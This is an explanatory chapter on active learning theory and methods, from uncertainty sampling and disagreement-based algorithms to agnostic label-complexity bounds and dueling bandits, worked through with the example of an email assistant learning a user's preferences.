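Binary search needs a draft at each score it tests. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes three ways for a learner to get its examples, including pools and streams. In the pool setting, the learner ranks all the examples in a large unlabelled collection and asks about the highest-ranked ones. In the stream setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide whether to ask about each one as it arrives. Streams suit devices with little memory, but pools are more common in applications.

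The learner can also invent examples, which lets it ask about any input, but people may be unable to label them. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a neural network generated images of handwritten characters for people to identify, and many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognizable character. Invented examples work better when an experiment supplies the label. A "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast spent a hundredth as much on materials as it would have by choosing experiments at random.

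### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest common rule for a pool is uncertainty sampling:

1. Ask for the labels of a few random examples.
2. Fit a model to all the labels so far.
3. Ask about the example whose label the model is least sure of.
4. Return to step 2.

With two possible labels, the learner asks about the example whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. With three or more, "least sure" can mean different things. Suppose the assistant sorts drafts into "send", "revise" and "discard", and gives these labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 for one draft, and 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 for another. A learner that uses only the probability of the most likely label asks about the second draft, because 0.45 is lower than 0.50. A learner that uses the margin between the top two labels asks about the first, where the margin is only 0.02. Entropy, which takes all three probabilities into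 account, is 1.12 bits for the first draft and 1.54 for the second, so a learner that uses it also asks about the second. Settles reports that comparisons of these measures have had mixed results, though all of them generally beat random labelling. When the task was to tell baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for 30 random ones.

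### Query by committee

Uncertainty sampling relies on a single model's prediction, which doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by committee*, proposed training several models on the same labels and asking about the example on which their predictions disagree most.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed a version in which the learner receives a stream of examples and asks for a label only when the two members of its committee predict different labels. They proved that error falls exponentially with the number of questions, provided that the information gained per question stays above some positive level.

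Larger committees can measure degrees of disagreement. If four members split two against two, the entropy of their votes is 1 bit, and if they split three to one, it is 0.81 bits. Settles found no agreement on the best size but noted that two or three members often work well. In computational chemistry, where a "label" is the result of a reference calculation, *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gives three to eight members as typical. One such committee learned to model liquid water, several forms of ice and the surface between water and air from just 814 calculations.

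According to *Generative Verification* (2026), the modern forms of the method are ensembles of networks and Monte Carlo dropout. Training many large neural networks is expensive, whereas Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

A finer measure is possible when the committee members predict probabilities instead of voting. *Beyond Labels* (2026) subtracts the average entropy of the members' individual predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. The difference estimates only the epistemic uncertainty. The learner is therefore less likely to ask about a neutral word such as "table", for which people's labels are mostly noise.

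### Asking only where consistent rules disagree

A committee is a small sample of the version space. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, proposed using all of it. Other researchers call their algorithm CAL, after their initials. For each example that arrives, CAL does the following:

1. Look for a rule that fits every label so far and gives the new example a "yes".
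2. Look for a rule that fits every label so far and gives it a "no".
3. If both exist, ask for the label. If only one exists, record the label it gives without asking.

The disagreement region is the set of examples on which at least two rules in the version space disagree. CAL asks about exactly the examples in this region.

To compare CAL with uncertainty sampling, suppose the user has rejected a draft with a formality score of 0.10 and accepted one with a score of 0.90. Seven more drafts arrive in the order shown below. Uncertainty sampling can choose from all seven after they arrive, and it estimates the threshold as the midpoint between the highest rejected score and the lowest accepted one.

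| Score | User's view | Uncertainty sampling | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Reject | Doesn't ask | Question 1 |
| 0.95 | Accept | Doesn't ask | Infers "accept" |
| 0.70 | Accept | Question 2 | Question 2 |
| 0.15 | Reject | Doesn't ask | Infers "reject" |
| 0.50 | Reject | Question 1 | Question 3 |
| 0.60 | Reject | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| 0.80 | Accept | Doesn't ask | Infers "accept" |

Both methods narrow the threshold to between 0.60 and 0.70, but CAL needs one more question. It first asks about the draft at 0.25 because the threshold could still be below 0.25, even though most of the remaining thresholds would reject that draft. A committee of two thresholds drawn at random between 0.10 and 0.90 would disagree about this draft only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for the draft at 0.50.

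Dasgupta calls CAL "mellow" because it asks any question whose answer it can't infer, without looking for the most informative one. Uncertainty sampling is more aggressive, which helps in this example but can make the learner miss something important.

### How uncertainty sampling can get stuck

Dasgupta describes a case with four groups of examples on a line. The table adapts it to the email assistant, with scores spread evenly within each group.

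| Formality score | Share of drafts | Drafts the user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 45% | None |
| 0.30 to 0.35 | 5% | All |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 5% | Those above 0.55 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 45% | All |

No threshold fits all of these preferences. The best is around 0.25, which wrongly accepts the drafts between 0.50 and 0.55 and so has an error rate of 2.5%.

If the assistant starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. Suppose they do, and the highest rejected score is 0.19 and the lowest accepted score is 0.87. The estimated threshold is then 0.53, so the assistant asks about a draft with that score, and the user rejects it. The estimate moves to 0.70, where there are no drafts, so the assistant asks about the nearest one, at 0.60, and the user accepts it. After that, every question falls between 0.53 and 0.60, and the estimate settles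 at 0.55.

This rule rejects every draft between 0.30 and 0.35, so its error rate is 5%, twice that of the best threshold. More labels won't help, because the assistant is confident about those drafts and never asks about them. The rule fits the labels the assistant already has perfectly, so the assistant can't detect the problem from its data. This is called sampling bias, because the labelled examples no longer represent the ones on which the rule will be used.

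Cohn and colleagues found the same problem in a neural network that had to learn two separate regions. The initial sample missed one of them, and after ten rounds of questions the network still had not learned it. They noted that the usual training method tends to make networks overconfident about unexplored parts of the input space. To address this, they trained one network to classify as few examples as positive as the labels allowed and another to classify as many as positive as the labels allowed, then asked about examples that the two networks classified differently.

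### Spreading the questions out

Choosing varied examples makes the learner less likely to overlook a whole group. It also avoids redundancy when the learner sends several questions at once. The 20 drafts closest to a threshold may be nearly identical, and *ActiveAugment* (2026) calls selecting such a batch wasteful.

*Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) combines uncertainty with variety. To choose B examples, it shortlists a larger number with the highest uncertainty, then picks the B from that list that best cover the pool. To measure coverage, it multiplies each pool example's uncertainty by its similarity to the nearest chosen example and averages the results.

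Suppose the assistant can ask about two of three drafts. Two of the drafts are near-copies, with a similarity of 0.95 to each other and an uncertainty of 0.9 each. The third has an uncertainty of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. If the assistant considered only uncertainty, it would choose the two near-copies, for a coverage of 0.62. Choosing one near-copy and the third draft raises coverage to 0.82.

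This doesn't fully solve the problem of the missed group, because a draft that the model is wrongly confident about may never make the shortlist. Dasgupta describes a method that instead arranges the pool in a tree of clusters within clusters and asks about random examples from each cluster in use. When a cluster's labels are mixed, the method splits the cluster and asks more questions in the parts that are still mixed. At the end, it gives each cluster its most common label. On the four groups of drafts, the method soon stops asking about the large groups, whose labels all agree, and concentrates on the small ones.

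How well cluster-based selection works depends on how closely the clusters match the labels. In a set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, Dasgupta found 50 clusters that would mislabel only 12% of the images if each cluster were given a single label. But a clustering program may group together drafts that differ in the way the user cares about.

### When one answer is not enough to reject a rule

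CAL considers the group that uncertainty sampling missed. After the ten starting labels, its version space contains every threshold between 0.19 and 0.87, so it will ask about a draft at 0.32 if one arrives. But CAL assumes that some rule fits every answer, so it permanently discards any threshold that contradicts one. If a draft at 0.52 arrives first, the user rejects it, and CAL discards every threshold below 0.52, including the best one. It then settles at 0.55, as uncertainty sampling did. One time in three, a draft between 0.50 and 0.55 arrives before any between 0.30 and 0.35.

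Binary search has the same weakness. If the true threshold is 0.3 and the user mistakenly rejects the draft at 0.5, the search never tests below 0.5 again. Such mistakes are especially likely in active learning because the most informative examples often have the noisiest labels, as *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) points out. Zhu deals with this by letting the learner abstain on uncertain examples for a controlled penalty.

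Balcan and colleagues' own solution is A², short for "agnostic active". It eliminates a rule only when there is strong statistical evidence that another is better:

1. Find the region where the remaining rules disagree.
2. Ask for the labels of random examples from that region.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper confidence limit for each rule's error rate there.
4. Eliminate every rule whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
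5. If the disagreement region has shrunk by at least half, start again with a fresh sample from the smaller region. Otherwise, add more labels to the current sample.

A² multiplies the possible difference between its chosen rule and the best one by the probability of the region, and stops when the result is at most the target error.

Focusing on the disagreement region also makes the thresholds easier to compare. Across all drafts, the thresholds 0.25 and 0.55 have error rates of 2.5% and 5%. If only thresholds between 0.20 and 0.85 remain, the disagreement region consists of the two small groups, where their error rates rise to 25% and 50%. Only one draft in ten falls in this region, so random labelling would need about ten times as many labels to gather the same evidence.

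With high probability, A² never discards the best rule, and it never needs many more labels than passive learning. But tracking every rule that is still possible appears intractable for a neural network. Dasgupta adds that confidence limits for most kinds of rules are very loose, so methods like this tend to keep too many rules and request too many labels.

### Weighting the answers

The learner in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) does not use a version space. For each incoming example, it chooses a probability p, asks for the label with that probability, and weights any label it receives by 1/p. A label it had a 10% chance of requesting therefore counts ten times, to make up for nine similar examples that it probably skipped.

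To estimate a rule's error rate, the learner adds up the weights of the answers the rule gets wrong and divides by the number of examples seen, including those it didn't ask about. Each example the rule would get wrong contributes 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is p × (1/p) = 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any p above zero.

Suppose the assistant sees 1,000 drafts in the proportions given earlier. It asks about all 50 drafts in the group from 0.50 to 0.60 and about each of the others with probability 0.1. On average, it gets 145 answers.

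| | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the rule gets wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Share of the 145 answers | 17% | 3% |
| Weighted error estimate | 2.5% | 5% |
| True error rate | 2.5% | 5% |

Without weights, the worse rule looks far better because the assistant asked so many questions in the one region where that rule does well. Adding the weights makes the estimates match the true error rates.

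These are averages, and a small p makes individual estimates unreliable. If p were 0.01 outside the third group, there would be a 61% chance that the assistant asked about none of the 50 drafts between 0.30 and 0.35, and the threshold at 0.55 would then appear to make no errors. A single answer about one of those drafts would raise the threshold's estimated error rate to 10%. Uncertainty sampling effectively sets p to zero for examples the model is sure about, and no weight can correct the estimate in that case.

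Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore set p by comparing the rule that has the lowest weighted error so far with the best rule that gives the new example the opposite label. If the two have nearly the same weighted error, the learner always asks. If the gap G between their errors is larger, p is roughly proportional to log k / (k × G²) for the kth example, so doubling the gap cuts p to about a quarter. In the case where uncertainty sampling got stuck, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.53 fit the ten starting labels equally well. If the next draft had a score of 0.32, between those thresholds, this learner would certainly ask about it.

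The method can use ordinary training software, since it only needs to find the best rule overall and the best rule with one label reversed. An early mistake doesn't permanently eliminate any rule. A company can reuse the weighted labels to train a different kind of model later, whereas labels collected by CAL or A² are biased towards the region where their particular rules disagreed.

### How quickly the questions run out

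CAL saves labels only if the disagreement region shrinks as the remaining rules get closer to the best one. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, measures this with the disagreement coefficient, theta. Let the distance between two rules be the probability that they disagree on a random example. Take all the rules within distance r of the best rule, and let DIS(r) be the set of examples on which at least two of them disagree. Then

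theta = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(DIS(r)) / r

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the best threshold is 0.6. The thresholds within 0.1 of it run from 0.5 to 0.7, and they disagree only about drafts with scores in that range. A draft falls in that range with probability 0.2, so the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2. The ratio is also 2 for any small distance r, because the threshold can move by r in either direction, which gives a region with probability 2r. For large r, the region reaches the end of the scale and the ratio is lower, so theta is 2.

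Once every remaining rule is within distance r of the best, CAL asks about at most a fraction theta × r of new examples. With theta = 2 and r = 0.01, that is at most 2% of drafts. A smaller theta also gives a smaller upper bound on the total number of labels.

Theta can be much larger for other rules. Suppose the user accepts only drafts with scores between 0.40 and 0.42, and the candidate rules are all possible intervals. A rule that accepts only a tiny interval elsewhere wrongly rejects the 2% of drafts she likes and wrongly accepts a few others, so its distance from the best rule is barely above 0.02. Because that tiny interval could be anywhere, the disagreement region covers the whole scale, and theta is 1/0.02 = 50. If the assistant picks drafts at random, it needs 50 on average to find an acceptable one, and each rejection before then rules out very little. After that, it only has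 to locate the two ends of the interval. Each end can move in two directions, so the ratio falls to 4.

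## How many labels does choosing the questions save?

The saving is easiest to calculate when some candidate rule matches all of the user's answers. CAL asks about a draft only if two candidate rules that fit the answers so far disagree about it. In this case it can infer every label it skips, so it learns exactly as much as a passive learner that had every draft labelled.

### Without noise

The number of labels CAL skips depends on the disagreement coefficient, theta, and the VC dimension, d. The VC dimension measures how flexible the candidate rules are by the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold accepts a draft and rejects a more formal one.

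After m drafts, the consistent rules differ from the true one on roughly d/m of all drafts, so CAL asks about the next draft with probability at most about theta × d/m. This adds up to at most about theta × d questions over the next m drafts, however large m is. Each doubling of the number of drafts roughly halves the error, so CAL needs on the order of theta × d × log(1/epsilon) labels to reach an error of epsilon, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, while passive learning needs on the order of d/epsilon. With evenly spread scores and a true threshold of 0.5, CAL asks for about 14 labels on average in the first 1,000 drafts and about 27 in the first million.

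The saving can disappear when theta grows as epsilon shrinks, as it does for intervals. In the earlier example, where the user accepts only drafts within an interval of width 0.02, the assistant needs 50 random drafts on average to find one she likes. If it may be wrong about at most 1% of drafts, it has to find the interval, because rejecting every draft would be wrong 2% of the time. The interval could be in any of 50 non-overlapping places, and checking them in order takes about 25 questions on average and 49 at most. If both the interval and the permitted error are a hundred times smaller, there are 5,000 places, and the average rises to about 2,500 questions. Choosing the questions halves the search, but the number of labels is still of order 1/epsilon.

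If the user could supply an example of a good draft, as in coactive learning, the assistant would avoid nearly all of these questions.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) uses the star number to describe which classes have this problem. It is the size of the largest set of examples in which each example's label can be changed alone by switching from one fixed starting rule to another rule in the class. For thresholds the star number is 2, since only the nearest draft on each side of the threshold can change by itself. For intervals it is infinite. Without noise, active learning clearly improves on passive learning in the worst case if the star number is much smaller than d/epsilon.

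### Succeeding without knowing it

Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan replied to such negative examples by separating the goal of reaching an error of epsilon from the goal of guaranteeing that the error is that low. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) explains that the two goals can require different numbers of labels.

If the user's interval has width 0.02, it takes about 50 random questions to find it. Binary search then needs about 10 more for each end to bring the error down to 0.0001. That makes about 70 labels, while passive learning needs on the order of 10,000. The number of labels needed to find the interval doesn't grow as epsilon shrinks. If the user accepts no drafts, a learner that starts by rejecting everything is right from the beginning.

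The learner can't tell which case it is in. After 200 rejections in a row, the interval may not exist, or it may have a width of 0.001, which 200 random drafts would miss 82% of the time. The learner could check its rule on fresh random drafts, but showing with 95% confidence that the error is below epsilon takes about 3/epsilon labels without a single mistake, or about 300 labels when epsilon is 1%. Active learning was supposed to avoid needing that many labels.

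In *Activized Learning* (2012), Hanneke extended the positive result. He showed how to turn any passive learning algorithm into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, whatever the true rule, except in trivial cases. This holds for any class with a finite VC dimension when there is no noise. *Universal Rates for Active Learning* studies similar guarantees, whose constants may depend on the unknown distribution of examples and labels. Such a guarantee is of little use to someone with a budget of 100 labels, because nobody can know beforehand whether 100 is enough.

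### When answers are wrong at random

Real users make mistakes. Suppose the user answers each question wrongly 20% of the time, independently of her other answers, and the assistant needs ten correct answers for its binary search. If it asks each question once, all ten answers are correct only 11% of the time. It could instead ask each question 30 times and take the majority answer.

On average, 6 of the 30 answers are wrong, and the majority is misleading only if at least 15 are. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent answers strays far from its expected value. Here the share of wrong answers must exceed its expected value by 0.3, and the chance of that is at most

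exp(−2 × 30 × 0.3²) = exp(−5.4) ≈ 0.0045

Across ten questions, the chance of at least one misleading majority is at most 0.045, so the assistant finds the threshold with just over 95% confidence using 300 labels. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of error, and an exact calculation shows that 15 repeats of each question, or 150 labels in all, would be enough.

Even this is wasteful, because the assistant settles each question before moving on. Better methods for noisy binary search keep a weight on every possible threshold and adjust all the weights after each answer. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, it carries at most 0.28 bits of information. Narrowing the threshold to one of 1,024 equally likely intervals takes 10 bits, so it needs at least about 36 answers.

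The number of repeats depends heavily on the error rate. If the user were wrong 40% of the time, the same inequality would require 265 repeats of each question. But for any fixed error rate below 50%, the total number of labels grows only slightly faster than log(1/epsilon), so active learning keeps most of its advantage for thresholds. Hanneke and Yang find a similar pattern for other classes. If answers are wrong with probability at most b, active learning keeps an advantage if the star number is much smaller than (1 − 2b) × d/epsilon.

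All of this assumes that the user's mistakes are independent, even when she judges the same draft again. If she misreads a joke in a draft as rudeness, she may reject that draft 30 times out of 30. If she has a fixed, mistaken view of 20% of drafts, the chance that at least one of ten binary-search questions is about one of them is 89%, whether the assistant asks each question once or 30 times. Asking about 30 different drafts with nearly the same score would solve the problem if the misjudged drafts were scattered at random, but not if their scores were all close to 0.5.

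### The price of a rule that doesn't fit

In the agnostic setting, the learner makes no assumption about where the misfits are. If the best candidate rule has error rate nu, the learner tries to find a rule with error rate at most nu + epsilon. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, cite earlier work showing that this takes at least on the order of d × nu²/epsilon² labels, however the learner chooses its questions.

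To see where this number comes from, suppose 20% of drafts contain a joke, and the user is nearly indifferent to jokes. She accepts either 52.5% or 47.5% of these drafts, and the assistant must find out which. It already knows her views on the other drafts. The best rule is wrong on 47.5% of the drafts with jokes, so nu is 0.095. The wrong choice adds 0.01 to the error rate.

Telling 52.5% from 47.5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,080 labels, even if the assistant asks only about drafts with jokes. A passive learner uses four-fifths of its labels on drafts without jokes, so it needs about 5,400. Choosing the questions therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of 5, which is far from an exponential improvement. More generally, if the indifferent group makes up about 2 × nu of all drafts, the assistant has to detect a tilt of order epsilon/nu, which takes on the order of (nu/epsilon)²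 answers about that group.

Could a learner always save by about a factor of 1/nu? Earlier general analyses couldn't show this, because they multiplied nu²/epsilon² by the disagreement coefficient or something similar. The extra factor comes from asking questions throughout the disagreement region:

1. Two rules that are each wrong on about nu of the drafts can disagree on up to 2 × nu of them. The disagreement region can therefore have a probability of order theta × nu.
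2. Comparing two such rules to within epsilon takes on the order of nu/epsilon² random drafts.
3. If the learner asks about every one of these drafts that falls in the disagreement region, it needs on the order of theta × nu × nu/epsilon² = theta × nu²/epsilon² labels.

According to *Active Learning*, the bound for A², the first algorithm for this setting, was even worse because it included theta squared. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that only worst-case lower bounds had justified the disagreement coefficient, which left room for better methods.

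### Hanneke's 2025 theorem

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed the extra factor from the leading term for every class of rules. The leading term is the part of the bound that dominates when epsilon is small compared with nu. For passive learning, it is of order

nu × (d + log(1/delta)) / epsilon²

where delta is the permitted chance of failure. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) has since settled the passive label complexity up to constant factors, which makes this a firm baseline. Hanneke's active learner reduces the leading term by a factor proportional to nu, to order

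nu² × (d + log(1/delta)) / epsilon²

This matches the unavoidable term. The table gives the leading terms for d = 10, delta = 0.05 and epsilon = 0.01, with all constant factors set to 1, so the numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Best rule's error rate, nu | Passive | Active, earlier bound, theta = 2 | Active, earlier bound, theta = 50 | Active, Hanneke's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,500 | 650 | 16,250 | 325 |
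| 0.1 | 13,000 | 2,600 | 65,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.3 | 39,000 | 23,400 | 585,000 | 11,700 |

The earlier bound improves on passive learning only if theta × nu is below 1. At theta = 50, it shows no benefit from choosing the questions, although a learner might still do well in practice. Under Hanneke's bound, choosing the questions cuts the number of labels by a factor of 20 when the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, but only by a factor of about 3 when it is wrong 30% of the time.

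The theorem also has lower-order terms, which can't vanish for every class. When nu = 0, the leading term is zero, but finding a short interval still takes on the order of 1/epsilon labels. The lower-order terms can also exceed the leading term at realistic sizes. In the first row of the table, a term of order d/epsilon would be about 1,000, three times the leading term.

Choosing the questions helps every class when there is noise, even though it helps intervals little without noise, because noise increases the number of labels needed for passive learning far more than the number needed for the search. With nu = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.001, and ignoring constants and d, the search for the interval takes 1,000 labels and the unavoidable term is 10,000, but passive learning takes 100,000.

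Hanneke's algorithm isolates the regions where comparisons between rules are noisiest and discards poor rules as it goes. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar strategy for passive learning. Its learner looks for two nearly equally good rules that disagree on many examples, sets aside the region where they disagree, and repeats the search on what is left. Eventually all the good rules nearly agree outside the regions set aside, so comparing them there takes little data. An active learner can then concentrate its questions on the noisy regions it has set aside. Together these have probability roughly of order nu instead of theta × nu, so the calculation above gives nu²/epsilon² without theta.

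The theorem is about the number of labels and doesn't guarantee that a program can choose the questions quickly. Searching through pairs of good rules is feasible for a short list of thresholds, but it looks hopeless for a neural network with billions of weights. A company training such a network can take the theorem as evidence that choosing questions can save labels, but it still needs another way to choose them.

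### Noise that fades away from the boundary

The example with the jokes is a bad case because the user is nearly indifferent to a fifth of all drafts. Often she is unsure only about drafts close to the boundary between good and bad. The Tsybakov noise condition expresses this by limiting how many examples can be close to a coin toss. As Hanneke and colleagues define it, the probability that a random example's chance of a "yes" lies within t of 50% is at most a constant times

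t^(a/(1 − a))

for some a between 0 and 1. A larger a means fewer examples that are nearly coin tosses.

Under this condition, the best possible passive learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/delta)) / epsilon^(2 − a) labels. Hanneke and colleagues proved this in 2026, closing a logarithmic gap that had been open for 20 years.

For example, suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the user accepts a draft with a probability equal to its score. The best threshold is 0.5. It is wrong 25% of the time, mostly on drafts with scores near 0.5. A draft's chance of acceptance is within t of 0.5 with probability 2t, so a = ½.

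Setting the threshold at 0.6 instead of 0.5 adds 0.01 to the error rate. To notice the mistake, the assistant can ask about drafts with scores near 0.6, of which the user accepts about 60%. Telling 60% from 50% takes on the order of 100 labels. Only about one random draft in ten scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so a passive learner needs on the order of 1,000. For an added error of epsilon, the same reasoning gives on the order of 1/epsilon labels for the active learner and 1/epsilon^1.5 for the passive one. At epsilon = 0.0001, the active learner needs on the order of 10,000 labels, compared with a million for the passive learner.

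The active learner's advantage keeps growing as the target gets stricter, but it never becomes exponential. This is because binary search leads to the drafts the user is least sure about, and each answer about those drafts gives very little information.

### Measuring against the best possible questions

The bounds so far describe the worst case for a class of rules. A particular collection of drafts may be much easier, and a good learner should take advantage of that.

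Price and Zhou give an example that can be adapted to 1,024 candidate rules and 1,034 drafts. Each rule accepts a different one of the first 1,024 drafts and rejects the other 1,023. The user's answers on the last ten drafts give the correct rule's number in binary, so asking about those ten is enough to identify the rule. But the rules disagree about every draft, so a learner that picks at random from the disagreement region asks nearly a hundred questions, on average, before it reaches any of the ten useful drafts.

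Their own algorithm would ask about those ten. It gives every rule a weight, starting at 1, and does the following in each round:

1. For each example, calculate what share of the total weight is on rules that say "yes" and what share is on rules that say "no". The smaller share measures how informative the question is.
2. Pick a question at random from the examples with high values.
3. Multiply the weight of every rule that contradicts the answer by about 0.82.

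A mistaken answer lowers the correct rule's weight, whereas in CAL it would eliminate the rule. The random choice in step 2 protects against repeated errors. If the learner always asked about the most informative draft, a consistent misjudgment of that draft could mislead it indefinitely. Because the random choice spreads the questions over many drafts, a few misjudgments can affect only a few answers.

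Another problem arises when most of the weight is on a cluster of similar rules that are all wrong. Nearly every question then looks uninformative because the rules in the cluster give the same answer. Price and Zhou solve this by halving the cluster's weight when choosing questions, so the learner keeps testing the alternatives.

Let m* be the smallest number of queries with which any algorithm, however slow, could solve the problem. Up to constant factors, Price and Zhou prove that theirs needs at most

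(m* + log(1/delta)) × log(N/delta)

queries, where N is the number of rules needed to approximate all the others to within nu. The comparison allows the best algorithm slightly different values of nu and epsilon. With 1,000 rules, log N is about 10 in base 2, and with a million it is about 20.

They also prove that this overhead is close to the best possible for an efficient algorithm. Finding a strategy that always comes within a small constant times log N of the optimum is NP-hard, even without noise. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible.

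Price and Zhou's guarantee requires epsilon to be at least a constant multiple of nu. Hanneke's leading term matters most when epsilon is much smaller than nu, so the two results cover different situations. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, Hanneke's theorem describes how many labels it takes to reach 11% error, while Price and Zhou's describes how many it takes to reach a few times 10%. Price and Zhou also assume that the learner knows how examples are distributed and can ask about any of them. The running time grows with the number of rules, which again excludes large neural networks.

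### Learning probabilities instead of labels

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person will choose one output over another, and a learner may want to estimate these probabilities. Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025) study this problem for the logistic function used in that model in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*. They measure error by the root mean square difference between the estimated and true probabilities, so randomness in the user's answers doesn't count as error.

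In their example, a draft can have any whole-number score from 1 to N, and the chance of acceptance rises steeply around an unknown threshold. Far from the threshold the user's answers are nearly certain, so binary search with a few repeats finds its approximate location, and a fixed number of further questions there determines the curve. For an error of 1/(20√N), this takes on the order of log N × log log N labels. Passive learning needs on the order of N, because random drafts rarely fall near the threshold. With a million possible scores, and ignoring constant factors, active learning needs about 40 labels and passive learning needs a million.

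For logistic regression in general, Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most d² times a polynomial in m* labels, times some logarithmic factors, where d is now the number of features. This guarantee is weaker than Price and Zhou's. If the best algorithm needs 50 labels (m* = 50) and the polynomial is a square, the polynomial alone contributes a factor of 2,500. The algorithm's final error may also be up to 17 times the target, and the theorem gives it only a 70% chance of success.

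The algorithm asks every question twice. Suppose the learner puts almost all its weight on two equally likely theories: that the user always accepts a certain draft, and that she never does. In fact she accepts it half the time. The learner already expects a "yes" with probability 50%, so a single answer gives the true theory no advantage on average. Two answers to the same question will differ half the time, and when they do, they rule out both the "always" and the "never" theory. The method requires the two answers to be independent, but a user who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it.

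## How should a learner choose which two answers to compare?

A learner with 100 drafts of one email has 4,950 pairs to choose from. How much it gains from a comparison depends on both drafts. If one is a finished email and the other is gibberish, the learner can predict which one a person will prefer, so it gains almost nothing by asking.

### Dueling bandits

In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) studied a learner that picks two of a search engine's ranking methods in each round and finds out only which one the user prefers. The search engine merges the two methods' results into one list, and the user's clicks indicate which method did better.

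Yue and Joachims calculate a round's regret by taking, for each of the two options, the share of users who would prefer the best option to it, subtracting 50%, and adding the two results. If the shares are 70% and 60%, the regret is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The learner may compare an option with itself, so its regret per round can fall to zero once it has found the best one.

Later work often measures the loss in utility instead, averaged over the two options. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that regret in win probability, averaged the same way, is at most a quarter of the regret in utility. It can be much less than a quarter, because win probabilities level off as the utility gap grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a draft whose utility is 5 below the best loses to it 99.3% of the time, and doubling the gap to 10 raises that only to 99.995%.

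Both measures count the worse draft of the pair. This may be too strict for an email assistant, since the user can send the better one. Weak regret counts only the better option. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes the Winner Stays algorithm, which carries the winner of each comparison into the next round. If one option beats all the others, the algorithm's expected total weak regret stays below a limit that doesn't grow with T. Its regret grows like log T when both options count.

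Yue and Joachims' algorithm keeps one set of weights. In each round it compares them with a copy shifted in a random direction, and if the copy wins, it moves the weights a step in that direction. Total regret is at most of order √d × T^(3/4), so halving the average regret can take 16 times as many rounds. In simulations, the algorithm did about as well as a similar one that received the exact win probabilities. But with hundreds of features, most random directions are unhelpful, which helps explain why a learner of this kind was so much slower than the preference perceptron in web search.

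Regret can grow much more slowly if there are only K options and one of them, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) cites a lower bound of order

sum over the other options k of log(T) / Delta_k

where Delta_k is how far the winner's chance of beating option k exceeds 50%. With nine inferior options that each lose to the winner 60% of the time, the sum is about 830 after 10,000 rounds and only 1,240 after a million. Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, give an algorithm whose regret is the best possible up to a constant factor.

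A Condorcet winner always exists if the choices are all based on a single utility, but pooled choices from different people can form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank three drafts A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) points out that a standard web search dataset has no Condorcet winner. A learner can instead look for the Borda winner, which has the highest average chance of beating the other options, or the Copeland winner, which beats the most other options. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) achieves regret of order K log T against the Copeland winner without assuming that a Condorcet winner exists.

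Learning from comparisons is harder than learning from scores when preferences can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) proves that the best achievable regret over T rounds is then of order T^(2/3), whereas a learner that receives scores can achieve order √T.

### How much one answer reveals

With Bradley-Terry choices, we can calculate how much a comparison reveals about the user's weights. Let z = phi(x, y) − phi(x, y′) be the difference between the two drafts' features, and let p be the chance that y wins. Write a = 1 if y wins and a = 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the answer is

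a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the gradient of this expression with respect to the weights simplifies to (a − p)z. The gradient is zero on average, and its spread measures how strongly the answer can distinguish nearby sets of weights. The Fisher information is the average outer product of the gradient with itself:

E[(a − p)²] × z zᵀ = p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

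The matrix z zᵀ records which combination of weights the comparison tests. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. For the same feature difference, about 25 comparisons at p = 0.99 therefore give as much information as one at p = 0.5.

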